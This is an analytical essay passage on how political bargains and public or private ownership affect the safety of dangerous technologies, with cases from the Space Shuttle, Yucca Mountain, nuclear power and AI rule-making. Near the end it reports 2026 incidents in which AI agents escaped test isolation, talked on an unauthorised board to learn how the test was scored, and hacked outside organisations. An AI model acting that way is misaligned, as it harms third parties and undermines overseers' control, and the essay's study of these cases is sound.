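- Would the technical terms change if one side lost an election and the evidence stayed the same? If they would, the negotiators are settling a factual question by strength. They can bargain over the risk the public should accept, and leave testers to judge whether a model meets that standard.
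- Does the body that decides have to give reasons, and do its findings support its decision? The law should say before the first hard case whether members vote on the separate findings or only on the outcome.
- Who asked for each procedure, and do they want the agency to work? A request from the industry may still be fair. A right of appeal to a court that must rule within ten days protects developers from arbitrary officials, but one that suspends every safety order for two years mainly protects them from the agency.
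- What will happen without the deal, and could either complete plan really pass? A disappointing law may be much better than another year without one. It is harder to justify if its supporters gave up a stronger plan that already had the votes.
- Can a later government repair it? Gutmann and Thompson accept that some deals improve on the status quo and still block further progress. A trial that expires after two years leaves both sides' plans available. A merger of five companies would be very hard to undo, especially if the people running the merged project did not want to give it up.

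## Evidence on whether politics makes technical decisions worse

The Space Shuttle is probably the best-documented example of a political bargain shaping a dangerous machine. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing everyone aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), traced the causes back more than 30 years and blamed the accident partly on "a series of political compromises that produced unreasonable expectations" of what the shuttle could do.

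### How the shuttle got its shape

At the end of the 1960s NASA wanted a 12-person space station by 1975, then larger stations, outposts on the Moon and flights to Mars. In this plan, the shuttle would only carry crews and supplies to and from orbit. President Nixon rejected the plan and had NASA's budget cut as far as was politically feasible. This left the shuttle as the only crewed programme the agency could hope to get.

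The White House budget office doubted that sending people into space was worth the money, so NASA promised savings. It argued that each launch would be cheap if one reusable vehicle, the space shuttle, launched all the country's satellites. The projected savings required 50 flights a year, which NASA could reach only if the military used the shuttle too.

That gave the Department of Defense a say in the design. It wanted the shuttle to carry 40,000 pounds in a 60-foot cargo bay and, on some missions, to circle the Earth once over the poles and land back on the West Coast. The Earth's rotation would move the runway east during that orbit, so the shuttle would have to manoeuvre 1,100 miles east on its way down. This required large delta-shaped wings and stronger protection from heat.

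The budget office wanted a cheap shuttle. In May 1971 NASA learned it could count on at most $5 billion over five years, and it gave up its design for a fully reusable two-stage vehicle. Early in 1972 its leaders told the White House that they could meet every requirement for $5.15 billion, and that each shuttle would fly 100 missions at $7.7 million a flight. Many officials knew that the studies behind these promises were too optimistic. Nixon approved the shuttle anyway, mainly because it would create jobs in key states in an election year and because he didn't want other countries to have people in space while America had none.

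Under a spending ceiling of $5.5 billion, NASA saved money on developing the space shuttle by accepting higher costs and risks later. It chose solid-fuel boosters because they were cheaper to develop, although they would cost more to operate and no piloted spacecraft had used them. It also left out a crew escape system because it believed the shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

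In 1985, its busiest year before the Challenger accident, the shuttle flew nine times. By then NASA needed an average of 67 days to prepare a returned shuttle for its next flight, compared with the ten working days it had projected. A flight cost more than $140 million, about seven times the promised figure after adjusting for inflation. In January 1986 a joint in one of the solid boosters failed and destroyed Challenger. NASA had designed the shuttle's wings for the military, but after the accident the military moved nearly all its future satellites to ordinary rockets.

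The Board concluded that trying to make the shuttle "all things to all people" had made it riskier than a design with more realistic goals. In its synopsis, which Spaceflight Now published, it called the shuttle a "compromise vehicle" that had never met any of its original requirements for reliability, cost or safety.

The shuttle may well have been worse than what the sceptics wanted, but nobody knows whether it was worse than what NASA wanted, so it doesn't quite qualify as a worst-of-both-worlds compromise. If the budget office had blocked it, the United States would probably have kept launching satellites on ordinary rockets, as it mostly did after 1986. That looks cheaper and safer than the shuttle, though it would have meant giving up much of what astronauts later did in orbit. The fully reusable vehicle NASA wanted never flew, and it might have cost more than the shuttle and been no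 safer.

The design didn't make either accident inevitable. Foam from the external fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing during launch, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's organisational culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the foam. Managers had got used to parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had survived. The Board also warned that complex systems "almost always fail in complex ways" (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, 2003). A better-run agency might have flown the same vehicle without losing either crew. But the political bargain also affected the culture, because managers were under pressure to keep to the flight schedule NASA had promised to win support for the shuttle.

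### Choosing Yucca Mountain

Congress made a different kind of political decision about nuclear waste in 1987. A 1982 law had told the Department of Energy to find a place to bury the country's most radioactive waste. By 1986 the department had shortlisted sites in Texas, Washington State and Nevada, and it planned to study all three in detail before recommending one.

The comparison of sites was far from finished. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (March 1987) that the department had just pushed some milestones back by five years. Every site still had technical problems to resolve, which could include radioactive contamination of groundwater, and the cost estimates were very tentative. The rock at Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site, was hardened volcanic ash.

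In December Congress ended the comparison with a law that Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada" bill. Congress dropped Texas and Washington and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that the department had to return to Congress for instructions if that site proved unsuitable. The Speaker of the House was from Texas and the majority leader was from Washington, while Nevada had a small delegation with little influence.

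Congress had a respectable financial reason to narrow the search. GAO reported that the estimated cost of the waste programme had grown from $23 billion in 1983 to $33 billion in 1987, and the department put the revised programme at $23 billion if Yucca Mountain was the only repository. According to GAO, the department later expected the study of Yucca Mountain alone to cost $6.3 billion. But narrowing the search left no backup site. In 1985 GAO had set out several ways for Congress to keep alternative sites available in case the preferred one failed. It later recorded the matter as implemented because, it said, the 1987 law had made the department's approach more conservative, but it also noted that the law allowed a repository only in Nevada.

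Nevada fought the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository for decades. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved the site, the state's governor vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the project soon afterwards. During his first term, President Trump asked for money to restart licensing, failed to get it, and dropped the idea in 2020. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code still required the energy secretary to study Yucca Mountain. The repository has not been built, and most of the waste is still at the power plants that produced it.

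Congress may still have picked the right site. The Energy Department's preliminary comparison in 1986 had ranked Yucca Mountain first. After a lawsuit revived the safety review, the nuclear regulator's staff finished it in 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, though the department still lacked some land and water rights. But a federal commission concluded that by suddenly naming a single site, Congress had given the impression that it chose for political rather than scientific reasons. If Congress had let the comparison finish, Nevada might have objected just as strongly, but the department could have answered with evidence from three sites.

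Yucca Mountain is also a poor example of compromise, since a majority put the burden on a weak minority, Nevada, which got almost nothing in return. For AI, the closest parallel would be a law that named one company's safety method as the national standard while testers were still comparing it with others.

### Apollo and the 737 MAX

The Apollo program shows that political direction does not always ruin engineering. President Kennedy committed the country to landing people on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, largely to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA did it in July 1969.

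Politicians set Apollo's goal and deadline, funded it generously for several years, and mostly left the method to NASA. In 1962 NASA's engineers chose to send a small landing craft down from lunar orbit. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, publicly opposed the plan. Kennedy could have imposed a compromise, but he let NASA's choice stand. Ten years later, the space shuttle's designers had much less freedom because they had to meet both a fixed budget and the military's requirements.

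Apollo's deadline still contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. In the rush before the test, NASA had accepted a cabin full of pure oxygen and a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly. NASA still had the money to redesign the spacecraft afterwards, and did so. Politics also decided where some of the work went, which is one reason Houston has a space centre. That probably made Apollo more expensive, but it didn't affect whether the rockets worked.

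Private firms can make bad bargains of their own, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. When its rival Airbus offered airlines a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, Boeing put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which could push the plane's nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software to push it back down. Airlines wanted their pilots to switch from older 737s without expensive simulator training. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to play down the new software, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

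The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing everyone aboard. As with the shuttle, a promise made to sell the product limited what its engineers could do. But this promise came from a company competing for customers, and no politician had asked for it. The government was also partly to blame, because the aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification.

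### Why famous failures mislead

Commissions investigate failures, not successes, so people who study politics and engineering read mostly about disasters. After a disaster, investigators look for every bad compromise in the programme's history. They usually find some, because nearly every large public programme has them.

To find out whether political changes make big programmes more likely to fail, a researcher has to compare failure rates with and without those changes, which means counting successes as well as failures. Suppose politicians reshape 80 of every 100 programmes, and one programme in ten fails whether they do or not. On average, politicians will have reshaped eight of the ten failures, so anyone who studies only the failures could blame politics, even though it does not raise the failure rate in this example.

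Columbia was lost on the shuttle programme's 113th flight, and Challenger had been lost earlier, so about 1.8% of flights had ended in disaster. The Columbia board put the failure rate of rockets at between 2% and 5%, whatever country built them. The comparison is rough, because a failed satellite launch usually costs money, while each shuttle disaster killed seven people who had no escape system. But it suggests that the political bargain may have affected the cost of flights and crews' chances of surviving a failure more than it affected how often the shuttle failed.

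A writer can choose successes as selectively as failures, so pairing the shuttle with Apollo doesn't remove the selection bias. The four cases are more useful for deciding what to measure. They suggest that political direction does less damage when it sets a goal than when it sets a specification or ends a test early.

### What happened across 614 programmes

Scoring good and bad programmes alike is a better test. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Agencies and budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which produced a score from 0 to 100. Half the score came from results, and the rest from purpose and design, planning, and management. Lewis linked 614 programmes to the 245 officials who ran the bureaus responsible, and compared scores under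 political appointees with scores under career civil servants.

Programmes under career managers averaged about 70, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees about 64. But appointees tended to run larger bureaus with more expensive programmes, which might be harder to manage. Lewis therefore controlled for the size and type of each programme, some features of the bureau, and which parties had held power when the programme began. A gap of 5 to 6 points remained.

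That is a modest difference, enough to move a programme from the 5th percentile to the 10th, or from the 90th to the 95th. The standard error was about 2 points, so the real gap could plausibly be between 1 and 10 points.

Experience seems to explain part of the gap between appointees and careerists. Managers who had already worked in the bureau scored 4 to 5 points higher, and ten more months in the job added another 2 to 2.5, up to a limit. Career managers had held their posts for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees. The appointees' business experience and higher degrees made no measurable difference. Bureau chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 or 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and careerists, though only 7% of the programmes had such a chief. This gives some support to fixed terms for AI experts, but the Supreme Court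 has since made such terms much harder to protect.

Political experience helped in one area, programmes' purpose and design, where managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored about 13 or 14 points higher out of 100. They seem to have been better at turning political wishes into a clear aim that the budget office would accept, but their programmes didn't get better results.

Lewis also tested Moe's claim that an agency's opponents help to design it badly. Programmes created when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress scored about 4 points lower than those created under one party. This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the harm done by compromise, but it's weak evidence. Divided government is only a rough sign that a programme began as a compromise, because members of a party bargain with each other even when it controls both branches. If compromise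 damages a programme's design, it should also lower the design part of the score, but when Lewis analysed that part separately, the gap was under 2 points, with a standard error of 4, and could easily have been chance. About half the programmes had full marks for design, which makes any real difference hard to detect.

The scores came from a political office. According to *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort*, earlier studies found that liberal agencies and programmes did worse in the reviews. This would distort Lewis's comparison only if appointees were more likely to run the programmes reviewers disliked. He expected any favouritism to help Bush's own appointees, which would hide part of the gap. Some appointees might also have wanted a programme to fail, but the gap grew when he left out programmes created while Democrats held both branches.

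A more serious problem is that managers were not assigned at random. Presidents may send appointees to troubled programmes, and Lewis's controls may not fully account for this. The budget office also graded each programme in words, from "ineffective" to "effective". With all his controls in place, Lewis couldn't show that appointees' programmes got worse grades. He relied more on the numerical scores because they carried more information and were harder to manipulate.

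A later study by Nick Gallo and Lewis covered 1,016 programmes and separated appointees by background. The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013) reported that programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by careerists. So the problem may be the choice of loyalists more than political appointment in general. Appointing an experienced engineer to lead an AI agency might do little or no harm to its performance.

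These studies measure management, and a well-run agency can still make a bad technical decision. Still, they suggest that political control does some harm on average, though far less than one might expect from the shuttle or Yucca Mountain.

### DeepSeek and sensitive words

Governments can also influence AI through the rules developers train into their models. If a political rule about one subject made a model worse at an unrelated task, users might never notice.

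CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tries to test for this. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases unrelated to the work to the model's instructions, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations, including one with no added phrase, and ran every task five times with each. Another AI model then rated how secure the code was. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that this model had correctly identified vulnerable code 91% of the time.

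DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

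Each combination had 250 answers, so about 68 of the Tibet answers were vulnerable, compared with a normal 47 or 48. With 121 combinations, a few would probably differ by that much by chance. The pattern across several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive makes chance a less likely explanation, but an independent team should repeat the test, preferably with a fixed list of phrases and more runs of each. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about unsafe code.

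The refusals are stronger evidence of political training. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike had run the model without the filters on DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

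CrowdStrike says it doesn't know why the code got worse, but thinks it's unlikely that DeepSeek taught the model to sabotage anyone. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain groups as bad, and the model may then have behaved badly whenever those groups came up. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

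CrowdStrike's result could also have a nonpolitical explanation. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) links small random changes to a request, such as typos and rewording, to less secure code from several models. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. Neither study tested CrowdStrike's result. But a model has probably seen very little code written for factories in Tibet, and an unusual request might lead to worse code regardless of any political bias in the model.

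### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic tried letting ordinary people write a model's rules. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to recruit a broadly representative sample of American adults, who proposed short statements and voted on one another's through an online platform called Polis. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, and compared the two.

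The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

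This experiment comes closer than the DeepSeek test to isolating the effect of who writes the rules, because the researchers used similar training with two lists of rules. They found no loss of ability from public input. But the participants weren't bargaining over power or money, and the researchers removed duplicates, rewrote statements and left out those without wide support. Politicians also have to settle divisive questions, where bad compromises are most likely.

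OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested agreement more than quality. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked possible answers to between 5 and 20 questions on which people might reasonably disagree. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

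The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the written rules were unclear. The participants also judged each case in isolation, without weighing wider dangers such as mass manipulation, and OpenAI didn't ask them afterwards whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant. It adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

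In January 2026 OpenAI followed this up with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset that pairs people's rankings with explicit scoring rules, so that others can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these rules could predict human rankings that the researchers had held back. This makes public input easier to check, but the public still only advises. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version.

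### The US order on ideological neutrality

The American government has also tried to influence what models say about politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and admit when the evidence is uncertain. Under "ideological neutrality", a developer shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. New contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing the model if the government cancels over a breach of these rules. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December.

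The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell everyone else a model with any political leaning. That makes the order much narrower than the Chinese rules. But training separate versions of a model is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts may give everyone the same one.

Testers can check parts of the order fairly well. They could count a model's factual errors, or ask it for the best case for each side of a tax debate and have readers who don't know which company made it compare the answers. Other parts depend on who is judging. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI and gives no example from the right, so a supplier might reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias. The supplier's safest response could be to offer a model that avoids contested subjects,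 including some on which the evidence is clear. Researchers could test whether this has happened by giving the same factual questions to versions of a model from before and after the order.

### Separating political input from bad rules

If a parliament and a company's engineers wrote the same rule, and the developer trained a model on it in the same way, the model would behave the same unless the training text named the rule's author. Politics can therefore harm a model only by changing what the rules contain or how developers apply them. The useful questions are whether political bodies write worse rules on average and, if so, whether better drafting and testing would fix them.

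Researchers could test whether politics explains the DeepSeek result by replacing Tibet in the prompts with places that are just as rare in computer code but aren't politically sensitive in China. If the code gets equally bad, politics is probably not the cause.

They could then train four copies of one open model. Two would learn to refuse a politically sensitive subject, one from vague instructions and the other from precise rules with many worked examples. The other two would learn to refuse a harmless subject, such as gardening, in the same two ways. Each copy would then write code for a customer connected with the subject it had learned to refuse.

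| Copies that write less secure code | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| All four | Training a model to refuse a subject causes the harm |
| Only the two with vague instructions | The rules were badly made |
| Only the two with a political subject | Something about the political material causes the harm |
| None | CrowdStrike's result has some other cause |

This would show which kind of rule does damage, but not how often politicians write it. To measure that, researchers would need a large sample of rules from legislatures, companies and expert bodies, chosen before anyone knew how well the rules worked. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each rule could rate its clarity, and developers could train a separate copy of a model on each rule and test each copy. If the legislatures' rules did worse overall, but no worse than other rules of the same clarity, the remedy would be to test every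 rule before making it binding, whoever wrote it.

The same approach could work for engineering programmes. When the government approves a project, auditors could record each major requirement, who asked for it and why, and then track the successes as well as the failures. If politically motivated changes caused more trouble than engineers' changes of similar size and timing, better drafting would probably not be enough, and there would be a good case for keeping politicians out of the specifications altogether.

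## Whether states run dangerous technology more safely than firms

Even if politicians stay out of the engineering, somebody has to own a dangerous system and decide how much to spend on making it safe. A company keeps whatever it saves by spending less, while a government official usually doesn't. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny built an economic model of this difference in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) and used it to examine whether governments should let private companies run prisons.

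### What an owner gains by cutting costs

A government can't specify everything it wants in a contract. A prison contract can set the number of meals, but it can't easily define when a guard may use force. Hart and colleagues therefore assume that a manager can find ways to save money that make the service worse without breaking the contract. The prison's owner decides whether to adopt them.

Let e be the effort a manager puts into cutting costs, measured in money. That effort saves c(e) and does b(e) of harm to quality, so its net value to society is:

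c(e) − b(e) − e

A private owner keeps the savings, and other people suffer the harm. He carries on until one more unit of effort saves only one more unit of money. Writing c′ for the extra saving and b′ for the extra harm from that unit, he stops where:

c′(e) = 1

A public manager needs the government's permission for each change, and the government cares about the harm. The two sides bargain and split the net gain equally, so the manager stops where:

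½(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

The private owner cuts too much because he ignores the harm. The public manager cuts too little because he gets only half the gain.

Suppose effort e produces savings of c = 4√e. The private owner chooses e = 4 and saves 8, regardless of the harm he does. If the harm is b = 3√e, he causes harm of 6, and society loses 2 once the effort is also subtracted (8 − 6 − 4 = −2). The public manager chooses e = 1/16, which produces a net gain of about 0.19. If the harm is only b = 0.5√e, the private owner produces a net value of 3 and the public manager about 2.3.

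| Harm from cutting costs | Private control | Public control | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3√e | −2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| b = 0.5√e | 3 | 2.3 | 3.06 |

With these savings, private control is better whenever the harm is less than a third of the money saved. (Hart and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort does at least as much harm as the last. The square roots break that assumption, but the solutions still hold because the net gain from further cuts keeps shrinking.)

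Hart and colleagues also exclude from their model cost cuts that do more harm than they save, though they say the case is easy to analyse. This may be the most important case for AI, since skipping a cheap test could lead to a disaster. If b = 5√e, the private owner still chooses e = 4 and society loses 6, while the public manager makes no cuts.

The example leaves out effort spent on improving quality, which for AI would include inventing better safety tests. A private owner gets half the value of an improvement, because he has to negotiate a payment for it with the government. A public manager also gets half if the government can't replace him, but if officials can replace him and keep his ideas, he gets less and tries less hard. Suppose effort i produces improvements worth 8√i and the public manager keeps a quarter of any gain. Net of effort, improvements then add 12 under private control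 and 7 under public control, so private control is better even when cost-cutting does the greater harm in the table.

Most AI developers aren't government contractors, but Hart and colleagues note that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. Their model suggests leaving a system in private hands if a rule can specify what makes it safe. They apply this reasoning to weapons manufacturing, because an army can test whether a missile meets its specification and private firms have stronger reasons to invent. Much of AI safety is harder to specify. A law can require a developer to test a model for hacking ability, but it can't easily set how many days engineers should spend on a strange result that may mean nothing. The less a rule can cover, the stronger the case for public ownership, or at least for an outsider who can veto a particular cost cut.

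Another reason Hart and colleagues oppose private ownership of the armed forces is that a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, which might be too late. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for state control of superintelligence.

The argument so far assumes that officials want what is good for society. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who don't. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because he can sell a contract cheaply in return for a bribe, and one who rewards his supporters with jobs privatises too little. They don't consider a government racing a foreign rival. Such a government might approve dangerous cuts to get the AI system sooner, which would remove the advantage of public ownership.

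Their evidence from prisons is thin, as they acknowledge. Over 15 months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state gave the difference little weight because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. The company running a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, where a riot broke out in 1995, had hired former warehouse guards, as its contract allowed, but had broken the contract by giving them too little training. The immigration service had done less than it could to enforce the contract, and written rules protect people only if somebody enforces them.

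### Power plants, hospitals and water

American pollution law applies the same rules to public and private owners, which allows a much larger comparison. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) studies 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

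They expected public owners to break the rules more often than private ones. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Public bodies also have less to lose from breaking the rules, because their fines come out of public money and regulators can't realistically close a city's only water supplier. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

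Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, controlling for their size, their past violations, and the income and population of the surrounding county. Public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, an increase of roughly 9% relative to the average rate. The gap for serious violations was also about one point, but these were rarer, so the relative increase was about 20%. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more violations of testing and reporting rules.

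The finding on testing and reporting is probably the most relevant to AI. A water company can inherit a polluted river, but its managers are to blame if it fails to take samples or publish the results. A government AI project could likewise skip required tests or report the results late.

The evidence that regulators punish public facilities less is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take other formal action against public facilities, including water utilities, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

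These findings don't show that public ownership causes more violations everywhere. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility with federal reporting duties, the gap in air pollution violations was no longer statistically significant. They think the facilities were too varied to compare well. An earlier study of drinking water concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro say its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Public hospitals may also take on work that private ones avoid, and county statistics can't fully account for that. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

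The results are compatible with Hart and colleagues' model, which favours public ownership when owners can do harm that no rule forbids. Konisky and Teodoro counted violations of written rules, so public owners might do worse on their measure and still be more careful about harms the rules don't cover. But a government project would need written rules too, and they would be harder for a regulator to enforce against another part of the government. The political scientists Wilson and Rachal made this point in 1977, writing that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted by Konisky and Teodoro).

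### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Nuclear power shows how a stronger profit motive affects a dangerous technology. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the producers sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

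Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't, so that any industry-wide improvement would cancel out. She measured fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. Safety improved on these measures after the sales, but the size of the improvement was hard to estimate precisely because such events are rare.

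Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that electricity output at the reactors rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales. A reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to malfunction, so Hausman thought safety might have got worse. She suggests that the new owners maintained the plants better because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The old owners had less reason to worry about shutdowns, since regulated prices covered their costs anyway.

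Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later questioned these results in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which wasn't statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious conclusion is that the sales didn't make the reactors noticeably more dangerous and may have made them safer.

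Hausman's study tests profit incentives, not state ownership, because the reactors changed hands between private companies that earned money in different ways. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) notes that the unsold plants in Davis and Wolfram's related study of output belonged either to regulated private utilities or to governments. Because that comparison group mixes the two, it can't show whether a government would run a reactor better or worse than a company.

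Hausman gives two warnings that matter for AI. First, she couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller events. Second, her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because a malfunction costs the owner much less if the plant can keep running. The law also limits what a company must pay after a nuclear disaster, so profit alone gives it too little reason to prevent one.

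Nuclear operators also put pressure on one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Its inspections now affect what each owner pays the industry's shared insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on how insurance might regulate frontier AI, calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation but adds that federal regulators are an important check. In one case the institute forced out two senior executives of a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the government, which worked because the government could act on it.

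### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, ran the US government's nuclear work from 1946, including making nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to help private companies develop nuclear power and to regulate their safety. An official who demanded an expensive safety feature could therefore delay the industry the agency was trying to build.

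Critics accused the US Atomic Energy Commission of favouring the promotion of nuclear power over its regulation. In 1971 a federal court extended the requirement for environmental impact statements to nuclear reactors. A 1974 law then divided the commission's work between two new agencies, one to develop nuclear power and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to regulate its safety (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

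Separation removed the conflict but left the new regulator too weak. Rothwell writes that accidents and a rapidly changing industry overwhelmed its staff. Both public and private operators had serious accidents. In 1975 a fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant, run by the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and in 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, run by a private utility.

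A government that led an AI project while regulating AI safety would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. A separate regulator would help, but Konisky and Teodoro's evidence suggests it would struggle to punish another part of the government. The president, who would be in charge of the project, could also dismiss the regulator's leaders, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* now allows for most agencies.

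Government secrecy makes these problems worse. In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate government-sponsored radiation experiments on people since the 1940s. In one series, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body excreted it, mostly without telling them what it was. The committee reported in 1995 that officials had kept some information secret because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. Many of the experiments used tiny doses that probably harmed nobody, but the subjects often had no chance to refuse.

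The state owned the programme, and in principle its officials answered to the public. That didn't protect the patients, because the public didn't know about them. University hospitals did much of the work, so private institutions share the blame. The government eventually investigated itself and published its findings, but too late for many of the patients.

### The AI companies' incidents in 2026

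AI companies have also harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

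METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

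These incidents partly fit Hart and colleagues' model, because the harm was to other organisations and it would be hard to write a rule covering every way an agent might escape from a test. But nobody has shown that either company was trying to save money. A misconfigured test can be an ordinary mistake that a government laboratory could make just as easily.

The companies did bear some of the consequences. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped outside testing of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. But the companies chose these pauses themselves. Hausman's explanation for safer reactors depends on nuclear operators knowing that a regulator may close their plant after a serious malfunction. No American regulator had a comparable, clearly established power over AI tests.

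### Why nobody can compare the two records

As with the shuttle's flights, the number of accidents means little without the number of chances to have one, and both are available for nuclear power. The 104 American plants had about 50 unplanned automatic shutdowns in the 2007 financial year, or roughly one for every two plants, compared with more than 500 in 1985, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For more serious events worldwide, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one event a year for every 400 plants.

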